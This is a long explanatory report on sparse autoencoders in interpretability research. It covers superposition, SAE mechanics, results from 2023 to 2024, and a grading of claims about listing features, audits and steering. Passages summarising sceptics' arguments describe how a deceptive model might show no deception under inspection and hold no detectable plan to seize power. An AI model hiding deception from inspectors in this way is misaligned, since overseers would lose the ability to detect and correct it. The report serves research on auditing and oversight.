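# What sparse autoencoders were expected to deliver in 2023 and 2024, and what they delivered

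## What sparse autoencoders do and which problem they were meant to solve

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into pieces a person can interpret. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to work out how trained networks arrive at their outputs. Two papers from 2023 brought it to wide attention. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues) applied it to two small language models, and *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues) applied it to a one-layer model at Anthropic. Both teams reported pieces that were much easier to interpret than the models' neurons, and hoped the method would work on larger models.

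### Activations, neurons and superposition

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Each layer of the model computes a long list of numbers for each token, and the model uses the last list to calculate a probability for every possible next token. These intermediate lists are called activations. In some layers, each number is the output of a single neuron. A list of 512 numbers is also a vector, an arrow in a space with 512 dimensions.

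Looking at which inputs make a single neuron's output large mostly fails as a way to interpret language models. It works tolerably for parts of some image models, where researchers found neurons that detect curves. But in a language model, Bricken and colleagues describe a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages browsers send to web servers) and Korean text, so an observer learns very little from seeing that it is active. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

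Superposition is the leading explanation. A model may have use for more features (concepts or properties, such as "this text is Korean") than it has neurons. The hypothesis is that it represents each feature as a direction in activation space, a pattern spread over many neurons, and that these directions overlap. A plane has room for only two directions at right angles, but it can hold five that partly overlap. Overlap causes interference. When one feature is present, the activation also points partly along neighbouring directions, so those features look faintly present too. This does little harm if each feature is absent from most texts, because neighbouring features then rarely occur together. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) describes this as having far fewer active features than neurons, and far fewer neurons than features.

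In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) produced superposition in small networks whose features they had chosen. One network had to represent five features with two numbers and then recover all five. When the features were usually present, it kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When they were mostly absent, it stored extra features in overlapping directions. In a network with twenty features and five dimensions, the extra features first formed pairs pointing in opposite directions, then more complex arrangements as they became rarer. Purely linear networks did not store extra features. Doing so requires a function such as the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and so lets the network remove small amounts of interference.

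Elhage and colleagues called it very unclear how far this describes real language models. Nobody knew how many features there were to find, either, and two years later *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024) still described that number as poorly understood.

Bricken and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by building models without superposition, even models in which only one neuron was active at a time, but the neurons stayed polysemantic. To see why, suppose a model has a single neuron that is either on or off, and must handle four equally common contexts, each calling for a different next token. If the neuron fires in the first context only, the model predicts perfectly there and guesses among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron fires in the first two contexts, the model always guesses between two tokens, for a loss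 of ln 2, about 0.69. Training favours the lower loss, so neurons can become polysemantic even without superposition. The remaining option was to take an ordinary trained model and recover the feature directions afterwards.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

The recovery problem was already known in mathematics as sparse dictionary learning, which means describing each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned set, the dictionary. When the dictionary has more directions than the space has dimensions, a vector can be written as a weighted sum of them in infinitely many ways, and only the requirement to use few directions narrows the choice.

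An SAE does this in two steps. Its encoder turns the activation into a longer list, the sparse code, in which most entries are zero. Each entry is the value of one latent, the name used here for a unit of the SAE. The decoder then multiplies each latent's value by that latent's direction and adds up the results, which should come out close to the original activation. In the version that Bricken and colleagues used:

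$$\mathbf{f} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_d)+\mathbf{b}_e\big), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_d\,\mathbf{f}+\mathbf{b}_d$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the activation, $\mathbf{f}$ is the sparse code and $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is the reconstruction. $W_e$ holds the encoder's weights, and $\mathbf{b}_e$ shifts the threshold at which each latent switches on. The columns of $W_d$ are the dictionary directions, each of length one. The vector $\mathbf{b}_d$ is a fixed offset that the SAE subtracts at the start and adds back at the end. Training adjusts all of these to make the following loss small:

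$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{\mathbf{x}\in X}\Big(\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2+\lambda\|\mathbf{f}\|_1\Big)$$

$X$ is the set of training activations, and $|X|$ is how many there are. The first term inside the sum is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which is the sum of all latent values multiplied by $\lambda$, a number the researcher picks. Training uses no labeled text, and no term in the loss measures meaning.

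In a toy example, each activation has two numbers and the autoencoder has five latents. The offset $\mathbf{b}_d$ is zero, and the weights below are one set that works.

| Latent | Dictionary direction | Encoder's sum before the ReLU | Value for x = (3, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1.5x₁ − 0.5x₂ − 2.5 | 0 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | −x₁ + 2x₂ − 5 | 0 |
| 3 | (0.6, 0.8) | 2.5x₁ + 2.5x₂ − 12.5 | 5 |
| 4 | (−1, 0) | −x₁ | 0 |
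| 5 | (0, −1) | −x₂ | 0 |

Only latent 3 is active, and the decoder returns 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), an exact reconstruction. With λ = 0.1, the loss is 0.5. Setting latent 1 to 3 and latent 2 to 4 would also reconstruct the activation exactly, but the penalty would be 0.7, so training pushes the SAE toward using one latent. Lowering latent 3 from 5 to 4.95 would reduce the loss slightly, because the penalty would fall by more than the error would rise, so this loss favors a slightly inexact reconstruction by design. For the input (4, 3), latent 1 takes the value 2 and latent 3 takes the value 5, so the decoder returns (5, 4), with a squared error of 2. Training adjusts the weights to reduce such errors over millions or billions of activations.

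Bricken and colleagues chose SAEs over more powerful dictionary learning algorithms partly because SAEs can handle very large datasets, and partly because they worried that a stronger method might recover features that the language model itself can't access. This is less of a concern with an SAE, because its encoder is about as powerful as one layer of the model.

### What the two usual measures leave open

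People who train SAEs mostly track two numbers. The first, often written L0, is the average number of latents active per activation, which is how many items a person would have to look up to account for one activation. The second, the reconstruction error, measures how much of the activation the SAE loses. A larger λ lowers L0 but raises the reconstruction error. When both are low, the dictionary describes the activations compactly and accurately, which is useful but is a fact only about the dictionary and the data.

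In the toy case, an SAE can score well while missing the model's real features. Suppose directions 1 and 2 are real features of the model, say "Korean" and "dialogue", and the model arrived at (3, 4) by adding three units of one to four units of the other. The SAE attributes the activation to latent 3 alone. It matches the correct decomposition on reconstruction, which is perfect, and beats it on sparsity, because it uses one latent where the model used two features. This is why it is useful to reserve "latent" for a unit of the SAE and "feature" for something the language model represents. Cunningham and colleagues separated "dictionary features" from "network features", while Bricken and colleagues mostly used one word for both. Nobody has an independent list of features to check latents against, or even a settled definition of a feature. Elhage and colleagues considered three working definitions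 and warned against committing to one too early.

The same problem appears in real models, where no sparsity setting or dictionary size stands out as correct. When Cunningham and colleagues varied the sparsity penalty, error and sparsity traded off along a smooth curve, with no bend to mark a best setting. They took this as some evidence that no single correct decomposition exists, but wanted many more experiments before saying so firmly. Bricken and colleagues varied the dictionary size. With 512 latents, they found one for base64 (a way of writing binary data as text). With 4,096 there were three: one responding mainly to letters, one mainly to digits, and one to base64 strings that encode ordinary text. With 16,384 there were many more. They thought larger dictionaries represent the same features at finer resolution. That may be right, but the number of features found then depends partly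 on the dictionary size the researcher chose. The team also looked for a single score that would show whether an SAE was working, and found nothing satisfactory.

### The two studies of 2023

Cunningham and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, open language models with about 70 and 410 million parameters. They focused mainly on the residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads from and adds to, which has 512 numbers in the smaller model and 1,024 in the larger. One training run took under an hour on a single graphics processor.

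Rating thousands of latents required automation. OpenAI's GPT-4 received a few text fragments on which a latent was strongly active and wrote a description of the latent. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict the latent's values on other fragments, half of them strongly activating and half random. The latent's score was the correlation between predicted and actual values. With 150 units per method, SAE latents scored higher than the model's own coordinates, random directions and two classical ways of decomposing data, principal component analysis (PCA) and independent component analysis. The advantage was large in early layers and nearly gone in the last. Scores were also modest in absolute terms. The first five latents of one dictionary scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19.

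Their second experiment tested whether the latents affect the model's predictions. Given a sentence in which Alice hands something to Bob, the model should predict "Bob". The team ran a variant with another name in Bob's place, copied latent values from that run into the original one, and counted how many they had to copy to shift the prediction. They needed fewer than with PCA directions. This is better evidence than a readable description because it comes from changing the computation, though it covers only one narrow task.

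The SAEs missed information that the model used. Replacing the activations at one layer of Pythia-70M with the SAE's reconstruction raised the model's perplexity from 25 to 40. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so this is a large increase for a change at a single layer.

Bricken and colleagues studied a far simpler model, a transformer (the standard design for language models) with one layer and 512 neurons. They trained SAEs with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation vectors, and focused on the SAE with 4,096. In that SAE, they set aside 168 latents that never fired and 292 that fired on fewer than one input in a million.

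The team's main example was a latent for Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which this latent is active, and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. The neuron that tracks it most closely responds to a mix of non-English languages. In a second transformer, trained from a different random start, an SAE found a latent whose activity had a correlation of 0.91 with that of the first. The team said it had picked such cases because they were easy to check.

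To assess the typical latent, a co-author scored 412 samples without knowing whether each came from a latent or a neuron. The samples covered weak and strong activity in 162 latents and neurons, and the scale went up to 14. The median was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant he could not form a hypothesis. The exact figures are weakly supported because they come from a single rater on the team, but his taste alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap. In an automated test, Anthropic's Claude used only a description of a latent to judge which tokens the latent makes more likely. It was right 74% of the time, compared with 58% for neurons and 50% for guessing.

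As a control experiment in the paper, the team shuffled the entries of each of the transformer's weight matrices, which destroyed the structure learned in training, and then trained an SAE on the shuffled network. On the automated test of predicting when a latent fires, the median score was higher for the shuffled network than for the trained one. Many of the shuffled network's latents fired on one specific token, such as "file", which made them very easy to describe. The human rating and the test on output tokens did favour the trained model. Still, a network with no learned structure can get a good automated score. This should lower confidence in the scores that Cunningham and colleagues reported, because they compared their latents only with other directions in the same trained models.

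To measure how completely the autoencoder captured the layer, Bricken and colleagues replaced the layer's activations with the reconstruction. They estimated that this preserved 79% of the layer's contribution to prediction, and 94.5% with the largest dictionary. They advised taking these numbers with "a significant grain of salt". The zero point of the scale is deleting the layer outright, which is an unusually weak comparison. They also expected a long tail of rare features, where each further gain would require more latents than the last.

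### Probes, steering and enumerative safety

Researchers could already look for concepts inside a model without an SAE. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on the model's activations with labelled examples. To build one for Korean, a researcher collects activations from Korean and non-Korean text and fits weights that separate them. Probes take little compute, but someone has to think of the concept first, and a successful probe shows only that the information is present. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) describes an image model with a layer that detects snouts, fur and eyes. A probe on that layer will find a "dog detector" by combining them, even though the model assembles its dog-head detector only in a later layer.

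*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes probes from SAEs by their starting point. Researchers using a probe choose a concept and look for the part of the network that matches it, whereas researchers using an SAE get the parts first and then have to find out what they do. An SAE is attractive because it may reveal something nobody thought to look for, such as a latent that activates on base64 strings encoding plain text.

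Steering means changing a model's behaviour by altering its activations while it runs. In a simple version, Bricken and colleagues gave their model the numbers from 1 to 10, held the Arabic latent at its highest observed value, and let the model continue. In tests like this, the generated text matched their interpretation of the latent. Steering does not require an SAE, because it can use any direction, including one taken from a probe.

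The most ambitious use of SAEs was enumerative safety, the plan of going through all of a model's features to check that none is dangerous. A developer would like to say that a model will never deliberately deceive its users, but tests cover only the inputs somebody tried, and the model might behave differently on others. The model has a finite number of internal parts. If a person could list and understand all of them, a statement about every part would also cover untested inputs, and the list might reveal dangers nobody had imagined. Elhage and colleagues called this approach the most promising path they could see to such guarantees, and it is the main reason they cared about superposition, which hides the features that would have to be listed.

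Even a complete list of features would not be enough. A model that can follow the plot of a novel has to represent lying, so finding a feature for deception proves little. Elhage and colleagues expected the useful claims to be subtler, for instance that no deception feature takes part in certain circuits, the groups of connected features that carry out a computation. An incomplete list is worse, because the dangerous feature may be missing, and the list omits whatever an SAE fails to reconstruct. In May 2023, Olah, an author of both Anthropic papers, called the whole plan vague and highly speculative.

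## Collecting the claims and making them gradable

Olah attached so many warnings to enumerative safety that it is hard to say what could have proved him wrong. Much of what researchers and companies said about SAEs in 2023 and 2024 has the same problem. Most of their statements report finished experiments or express hope. Very few are forecasts, and almost none has a date or a number.

The collection covers public statements from 2023 and 2024 about what SAEs would make possible. Olah's *Interpretability Dreams* is a borderline case because it discusses solving superposition but not SAEs. It is included because Anthropic tried to solve that problem with SAEs a few months later.

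In October 2023 Anthropic announced *Towards Monosemanticity* in a short post for a general audience. Very different kinds of statement sit side by side in it:

- a result: the team had split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features
- an aim: the team's "next challenge" was to scale the approach up to frontier models, meaning the largest and most capable ones
- a hope: the work would "eventually enable us to monitor and steer model behavior from the inside"
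- something close to a forecast: "the next primary obstacle to interpreting large language models is engineering rather than science"

Other researchers can check a result. A team can miss or drop an aim without having believed anything false. A hope that something will "eventually" happen has no date by which it must come true. The sentence about engineering is riskier because, although it literally describes the situation in October 2023, it implies a prediction about what would happen once engineers got to work, and that prediction could be wrong.

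### What the companies said and how they hedged

The earliest claim about listing a model's features is also the most boldly worded. "Having a complete set of features might give one a hook to enumerate over," Olah wrote in May 2023. He made this conditional on solving both superposition and scalability (the problem of getting from millions of interpretable parts to an understanding of the whole), and he said the research direction had "a significant chance of not working".

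A year later, the wording in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) was more cautious. The team trained SAEs with up to 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized production model at the time. They thought it "quite likely that we're orders of magnitude short" of finding all the features, but they had no estimate of the total and weren't sure that "all the features" was the right way to think about it. They had too many latents to inspect one by one, so they used targeted prompts to search for interesting ones.

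OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (6 June 2024) described 16 million "oft-interpretable patterns" and warned that a full map of a frontier model's concepts might take "billions or trillions of features". It added that many of the latents were still hard to interpret. Neither company claimed to have a complete list of its model's concepts or to be near one, and OpenAI did not claim that most of its latents were interpretable.

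The companies sounded much more confident about scaling. In the week of the October 2023 post, Olah wrote on social media that he now saw mainly an engineering problem, still hard but with less fundamental risk. Templeton and colleagues began their paper, dated 21 May 2024, by recalling the worry that SAEs might not scale to state-of-the-art models and so might never contribute to safety in practice, then reported that the method had worked on Claude 3 Sonnet. Olah told *The New York Times* the same day that many other challenges remained, but that "the thing that seemed scariest no longer seems like a roadblock". OpenAI reported "smooth and predictable scaling" for its own training recipe. Apart from Olah's remarks, these are results, not predictions, and neither company predicted that ever larger SAEs would lead to an understanding of a whole model.

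The largest hopes were for safety audits, and these were also the most heavily hedged. Templeton and colleagues hoped that interpretability could become a "test set for safety", a way to tell whether a model that looks safe during training will also be safe in use. They noted that this would require the analysis to hold on inputs unlike those it came from, and they were encouraged that latents trained only on text also responded to images. Some of their latents fired on text about lying, hidden plans or biological weapons, but they warned readers not to infer much from the existence of such latents alone. They also stated that "the present work does not show that any features are actually useful for safety".

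OpenAI hoped for "strong assurances" about how powerful models behave, but qualified the phrase with "ultimately", "we hope" and "one day". Google DeepMind used similar hedging about *Gemma Scope* (2024), its release of more than 400 SAEs for its open Gemma 2 models. The company wrote on 31 July that further research "has the potential to help" the field protect against deception and manipulation by AI agents. This claim is about work other people might do with the SAEs, and it would be true even if the potential were small.

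The claims about monitoring and steering came closest to having a deadline. Anthropic's timeframe in 2023 was "eventually". OpenAI hoped that "in the short term" its latents would be "practically useful for monitoring and steering language model behaviors", and said it planned to test this in its frontier models. Google DeepMind hoped the research community would find real-world applications, and named hallucinations (confident false statements) and jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) as problems to work on.

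None of the three companies claimed that SAEs would do these jobs better than existing methods. Templeton and colleagues came closest when they found, in a few case studies, that their latents usually worked better than steering directions built by subtracting the activations on negative examples from those on positive ones. But they used only a handful of examples and said they had not rigorously compared their latents with other steering methods.

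### How the claims grew in retelling

By May 2024, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) had made a much stronger claim in a policy paper. It wrote that advocates of AI safety guidelines often point to the "black box" nature of AI models, but that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue", which it said ensured the integrity of open-source models.

This claim was false. OpenAI had more reason than most to advertise progress, yet it wrote in June 2024 that people "currently don't understand how to make sense of" the activity inside language models. No published result came close to guaranteeing the integrity of any model, open or closed.

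On the day the Claude 3 Sonnet paper appeared, people argued online over who was to blame for a16z's claim. Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher who had published ten numbered predictions about the paper two weeks earlier, complained that Anthropic oversold its interpretability work and wrote that this seemed to have led to the claim. Commenters replied that Anthropic's researchers had been clear that the problem was far from solved, citing Olah's remark about "other challenges" and the passage in the paper where the team doubts that its training objective captures what it really cares about. One commenter blamed only a16z, for telling governments things that were untrue. Another granted that Olah and his colleagues were good at saying what remained to be done, but held that when officials come to believe that interpretability is solved, somebody should ask where they got the idea. This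 commenter argued that a headline finding such as "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models" contributes to the mistake, and that researchers should write defensively even though this is a nuisance.

Both passages that the commenters cited date from the day of the argument, after a16z had made its statement, so they can't show what a16z could have read. The October 2023 post is better evidence. In it, Anthropic described success on a small model and named frontier models as the next challenge. A careful reader could not have taken that to mean "resolved", though a hurried one might have, by focusing on "engineering rather than science" and ignoring the words "we feel", "next" and "primary". But a16z's sentence mentions neither Anthropic nor SAEs, and Casper inferred the connection. Most of the blame belongs to a16z, although Anthropic had published a phrase that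 was easy to misuse.

Anthropic also worded its claims differently for different readers. Its information sheet *Unlocking AI understanding* describes the "significant potential" of this research for businesses. Most of the sheet is as careful as the research papers. Anthropic writes that the techniques "might" allow better control, and that it "can picture" using them to warn about deceptive models. But it also writes that, for customers in regulated industries, the techniques "promise an audit trail" behind individual answers. No research paper in the collection uses a verb as strong as "promise". The sheet has no date, so it falls outside the rule for inclusion and does not affect the grades.

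### What the doubters said

In August 2023, before either of that year's two SAE papers came out, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie published *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*. He warned that he had "erred on the side of making claims that were too strong" to start a discussion. He called enumerative safety "doomed from the start" for several reasons.

His main objection was that no feature is dangerous in itself. A unit that responds to pictures of guns may belong to a dangerous system or to one that recognises dangerous guns. People worry about abilities of the whole model, such as hacking or knowing that it is under test, which draw on many harmless parts. A model's awareness of its own situation, for example, might consist of knowing the date, the location and what users currently need. Deleting those parts would make the model less useful, and a system could still be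 deceptive without containing any single part that looks bad. He added that nobody had a settled definition of a feature, an objection that Lewis Smith of Google DeepMind later developed in an essay. He also pointed out that researchers had already labelled the neurons of image models automatically, but this had not changed how anyone makes such models safer.

The argument about guns works well against a naive version of the plan, in which someone scans a list for alarming labels. Elhage and colleagues had already rejected that version in favour of claims about circuits. Segerie knew of this reply and thought it only moved the problem from features to circuits. If the danger lies in how parts combine, a complete list of parts is at best a starting point. Its usefulness depends on how many combinations someone would have to check, and neither side had an estimate of that number.

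On audits, Segerie relied partly on the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, who had ranked interpretability tools on eight levels. Only the top two levels offered any way to counter deception, and Segerie judged that the field had reached level two. He also quoted Hubinger's point that a deceptive model need not be thinking about deception when somebody inspects it. A cleaning robot has no plan for what it would do in a jungle, and a model that has never had a chance to seize power may likewise have no plan to do so, in which case an inspector would find nothing even with perfect tools.

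Segerie's most general objection was that, whatever someone wants to do with interpretability, "it is probably better to do it without it". If DeepMind announced that it had discovered deception in a language model, he would expect ordinary prompting to have contributed more than interpretability. He had also followed Anthropic's early notes on dictionary learning and was milder about them. He found the team's negative results interesting but remained "unconvinced about the effectiveness of this approach".

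*How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, from December 2023, is a written dialogue between Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, and Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong. The sceptical side opened by arguing that current work was "very far from being useful", but that the dictionary learning results from SAEs were a positive update and the field was a reasonable bet for some resources. The more optimistic side agreed that the work was not yet useful, but hesitated to say "very far" because the future of a young field is hard to predict.

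The most interesting part of the dialogue is an argument about how much of a model an explanation has to cover. A common measure compares three losses, where a lower loss means better prediction:

$$\text{share explained}=\frac{L_0-L_E}{L_0-L_M}$$

$L_M$ is the loss of the full model. $L_E$ is the loss when the explanation replaces the model or a piece of it. $L_0$ is the loss of a crude baseline, such as a predictor that uses only word frequencies. As a made-up example, suppose $L_0$ is 7 and $L_M$ is 2. An explanation with a loss of 2.5 then scores 90%, but an older, weaker model with a loss of 2.1 would score 98%. The explanation might therefore cover only things that the older model could already do.

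The sceptics thought real models were in this position. One estimate in the dialogue, flagged as needing a check, was that any explanation below 98% takes GPT-4 down to the level of GPT-3.5. On that estimate, whatever makes a new model dangerous could lie entirely in the unexplained part, so an explanation would need to reach about 99%. The reply was that GPT-4 gets a few crucial things right that GPT-3.5 gets wrong, rather than being slightly better everywhere. A researcher might be able to explain those few things without accounting for every dull heuristic in the model. Part of the shortfall may also come from the crude way researchers remove pieces of a model to test an explanation.

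That reply is fair for anyone who wants to understand one particular behaviour, but it does not help enumerative safety, which has to cover everything. The participants were pessimistic about enumerative safety even while defending the field, and one suggested that it would have to meet a standard of about 99.9%. The 94.5% that Bricken and colleagues estimated for their largest dictionary looks low by comparison, though they measured it on a single layer and against a different baseline. One of the speakers wanted researchers to report a loss in terms of the training compute needed to produce an equally good model. Six months later OpenAI did so, reporting that passing GPT-4's activations through its SAE gave the performance of a model trained with roughly a tenth of the compute.

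Olah himself was the third source of doubt. In "The Next Five Hurdles," a note in Anthropic's July 2024 *Circuits Updates*, he wrote that a year earlier he would have named superposition as the most important open problem. He thought progress on it had since been very significant, but he now saw five more hurdles, followed by the final challenge of understanding the network.

The Claude 3 Sonnet paper, which Olah co-wrote, describes several such hurdles. Templeton and colleagues reported that their SAEs missed some features, and that an SAE trained on one layer can't isolate features that the model spreads over several. They suspected a similar kind of superposition in the attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between tokens. They were increasingly concerned about interference between the model's weights, which could make circuits hard to read even when the features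 are known. Even if all these problems were solved, the number of features and circuits would still be a problem.

Olah was optimistic about his five hurdles because few people had worked on them and a team could work on them in parallel, whereas superposition had held up nearly all the work that depended on solving it. But in a companion note he wrote that, without significant breakthroughs, it might be effectively impossible to resolve features below some level of rarity, which he compared to dark matter. Anthropic's SAE had latents for some neighbourhoods of San Francisco, while Claude also had information about individual coffee shops and street intersections. If each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such places, the model must have at least a hundred times more features, each of them much rarer. The estimate assumes that a model keeps a separate feature for every coffee shop, which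 nobody had shown. Still, it is striking that Olah raised this problem, since the idea of enumerating over a complete set of features was his.

### Four claims in two strengths

These statements reduce to four claims. Each needs a weak and a strong version, because supporters and critics often meant different ones and could both be right.

| Claim | Weak version | Strong version | Who came closest to the strong version |
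|---|---|---|---|
| Listing | Most latents are interpretable. | The dictionary covers the model's features well enough to go through them all. | Olah, May 2023, as a speculative goal |
| Scaling | SAEs trained on production models give interpretable latents. | Only engineering effort then separates researchers from understanding such models. | Anthropic, October 2023, as what the team felt |
| Audit | SAE latents contribute evidence to audits of deployed models. | SAE latents can show that a model lacks a dangerous property. | OpenAI, June 2024, as a hope for "one day" and for interpretability in general |
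| Monitoring and steering | People can use latents to detect and change behaviour. | Latents do this better than baselines. | None of the companies |

Each version gets one of four grades as of December 2026. "Met" means that public evidence satisfies the wording for the kind of model it covers. "Partly met" means that the claim holds for some of the models, tasks or latents and fails for others. "Not met" means that people tried and fell short, or that nobody has publicly shown the claimed result. "Cannot be graded" is for claims that nobody knows how to test. The strong listing claim can be tested, even without an independent list of features to compare a dictionary with, because it fails if researchers can point to things that a model clearly represents and its dictionary leaves out.

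The grades don't count successes that companies may have kept private. This is a little unfair to the companies, but giving credit for work that nobody outside can check would be worse.

Almost none of the statements has a date, so this report uses December 2026 as the deadline for all of them. "Not met" means not met by then, and the prediction may still come true later. OpenAI did express its hope for "the short term", and two and a half years is a generous reading of that phrase, so a failure there would count for more.

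The grade applies to the claim, and the hedge matters only for judging the speaker. Olah called his plan extremely speculative, so it would be wrong to hold him to it, but his modesty should not raise the plan's grade. If the strong listing claim fails, the plan has not worked so far, and Olah was right to warn people. Hedges also weaken claims to different degrees. "Might" and "has the potential to" are compatible with any outcome. "Quite likely" expresses a degree of belief, though turning it into a percentage would mean inventing a number. "We feel" marks a claim as the speaker's opinion without weakening it.

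Whether SAEs are "useful for steering" also depends on what they are compared with, and the companies' statements name no alternative. The weak version therefore requires only that SAEs can do the task, which is a low bar, since Bricken and colleagues had already steered their one-layer model in 2023. The strong version requires SAEs to beat a linear probe, a prompt or another established method on the same task. Nobody promised this, and a company could object to being held to its critics' standard. But a developer who can already train a probe with little compute has no reason to use an SAE that does the same job less well, so the comparison decides whether the method is worth using for that job. It is also the most direct test of Segerie's view that interpretability loses to the alternatives.

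The same rules apply to the doubters' claims. "Doomed from the start" is a claim about all time, so no result from 2026 can fully confirm it. If the strong versions of the listing and audit claims remain unmet, that fits both Segerie's view and Olah's, because Olah gave the plan a significant chance of failing. A clear success would refute Segerie outright. Segerie deserves some credit for taking the larger risk of being wrong, whatever the outcome.

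This collection is also biased in ways that no grading rule can fix. People tend to quote bold statements, so modest ones drop out. Most talks, grant applications and private advice have been lost, though they may have had more influence than the surviving announcements on where researchers spent their time. Anyone choosing statements in 2026 knows roughly how things went and will be drawn to those that now look prophetic or foolish.

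The statements aren't independent either. Olah is an author of *Interpretability Dreams*, *Towards Monosemanticity*, *Scaling Monosemanticity* and the July 2024 notes, so all four partly reflect his outlook. Nanda took part in the sceptical dialogue and also worked on Gemma Scope. For these reasons, a count such as "two of the four strong claims failed" would be weak evidence of how often promises in interpretability research fail.

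### The engineering sentence in full

Anthropic's sentence about engineering and science deserves the most care because it is the least hedged claim in the collection and has the most at stake. If it was right, the remaining work would need only money and effort. The wording also leaves several ways to defend the claim if it appears wrong. "Next" allows for scientific obstacles later, and "primary" allows for smaller ones at the same time. The team also did not define "interpreting" or explain where engineering stops and science begins.

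A workable definition is that an obstacle is an engineering problem if people know what they want to build and how to tell whether it works, but lack the computing power, data or tuning to build it. It is a scientific problem if they don't know what to build or how to tell whether it works. High cost is an engineering problem as long as somebody could conceivably pay. If every known method is too expensive for anyone, the problem is scientific, because somebody has to discover a cheaper method first.

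The obstacles that Templeton and colleagues reported seven months after the post show how the definition works. In their largest SAE, about 65% of the latents never fired on a sample of ten million tokens. This is an engineering problem, because they expected better training to reduce it. They also wrote that it was not clear what the true objective of the training should be, or how they would know whether they had balanced accuracy and sparsity correctly. That is a scientific problem by any reasonable standard. So is the problem of features spread over several layers, which they called very fundamental and did not know how to solve. Finding all the features is harder to classify. They estimated that it would take much more computing power than training Claude 3 Sonnet had. It also counts as scientific, because they concluded that this "won't be tenable" and that the field needed far more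 efficient algorithms.

None of this refutes the sentence, because a scientific obstacle can exist without being the next one or the main one. The sentence's narrow and broad readings need different tests. On the narrow reading, the next obstacle was the work of running SAEs on a large model. This reading is right if essentially the same method gives interpretable latents on a production model and larger runs improve predictably. It is wrong if the latents become unreadable as models grow, or if the method works only after someone changes the theory behind it. The natural time to check is the first serious attempt, in May 2024.

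On the broad reading, researchers needed only better engineering to understand large models. Evidence for this would be that their understanding keeps improving as they spend more, as measured by something other than the SAE's training loss, such as how well they can predict or correct what a model does. The main signs against it would be that SAEs get better at reconstruction without becoming more useful, that researchers still disagree about what a good SAE is, and that leading teams move to other methods instead of building larger dictionaries. The last is the weakest sign, since teams also change direction because of fashion or a shift in company priorities.

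The December 2026 deadline falls three years and two months after the post. That is short for a research programme, but it is fairer to this claim than to most, because well-funded teams should make steady progress on an engineering problem. If they have not narrowed the gap in three years, it was probably not an engineering problem. Three bad years would prove little about a scientific problem, which can go a decade without progress and then be solved in a month.

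## Grading the claim that features could be listed completely

A safety reviewer who wanted to go through all of a model's features would need a dictionary that includes everything the model represents. The dictionary would also have to be unique, because if two training runs on the same model give different dictionaries, one may include a danger that the other omits. Finally, its labels would have to be accurate, because the reviewer would read them instead of the activations. The strong listing claim requires all three conditions, while the weak claim, that most latents are interpretable, requires only modest accuracy in the labels.

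### Concepts the model knows and the dictionary lacks

Templeton and colleagues tested completeness directly on Claude 3 Sonnet. They chose families of concepts, such as physicists or London boroughs, gave the model a short phrase naming one member, and noted the five latents most active on the last token. Claude then wrote a description of each latent, and a human rater decided whether any description singled out the concept. The rater was fairly strict, and would fail a description of mid-century physicists that mentioned Richard Feynman as an example but barely pass one that stressed Feynman in particular.

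Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough and name tens of streets in many of them. But the team found latents in their largest SAE for only about 60% of the boroughs. London has 32 boroughs, so roughly 13 were missing from a dictionary with about 12 million latents in use.

Rare concepts were the most likely to be missing. The team took 100 to 200 chemical elements, cities, animals or foods at a time and checked how often each name occurs in text. A concept had an even chance of getting its own latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of latents in use. By this rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion latents in use. This is a problem for enumerative safety because a reviewer would especially want to find concepts that matter only in unusual situations, and these may also be rare in the training text.

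Templeton and colleagues pointed out that a missing latent doesn't have to mean missing information. For example, a latent for large cities that aren't capitals and another for places in New York State together identify New York City. This is a fair defence of the SAE, but it doesn't help the reviewer much, because twelve million latents form about 72 trillion pairs, far too many for anyone to read through.

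The test could also give false negatives and false positives. It covered five latents on one token in one layer, so it would miss a borough latent that fired more weakly or was elsewhere in the model. It could give false positives because it accepted a written description as proof that a latent exists for the concept, and such descriptions are often unreliable.

### The part that SAEs fail to rebuild

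The borough test finds gaps only where somebody thinks to look. Reconstruction error measures how much is missing but doesn't identify it. Templeton and colleagues reported that their SAEs explained at least 65% of the variance in Claude's activations, so up to 35% was unexplained. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) studied this remainder in smaller open models. The paper uses "dark matter" for everything the SAE fails to explain, whereas Olah had used it for features too rare to find.

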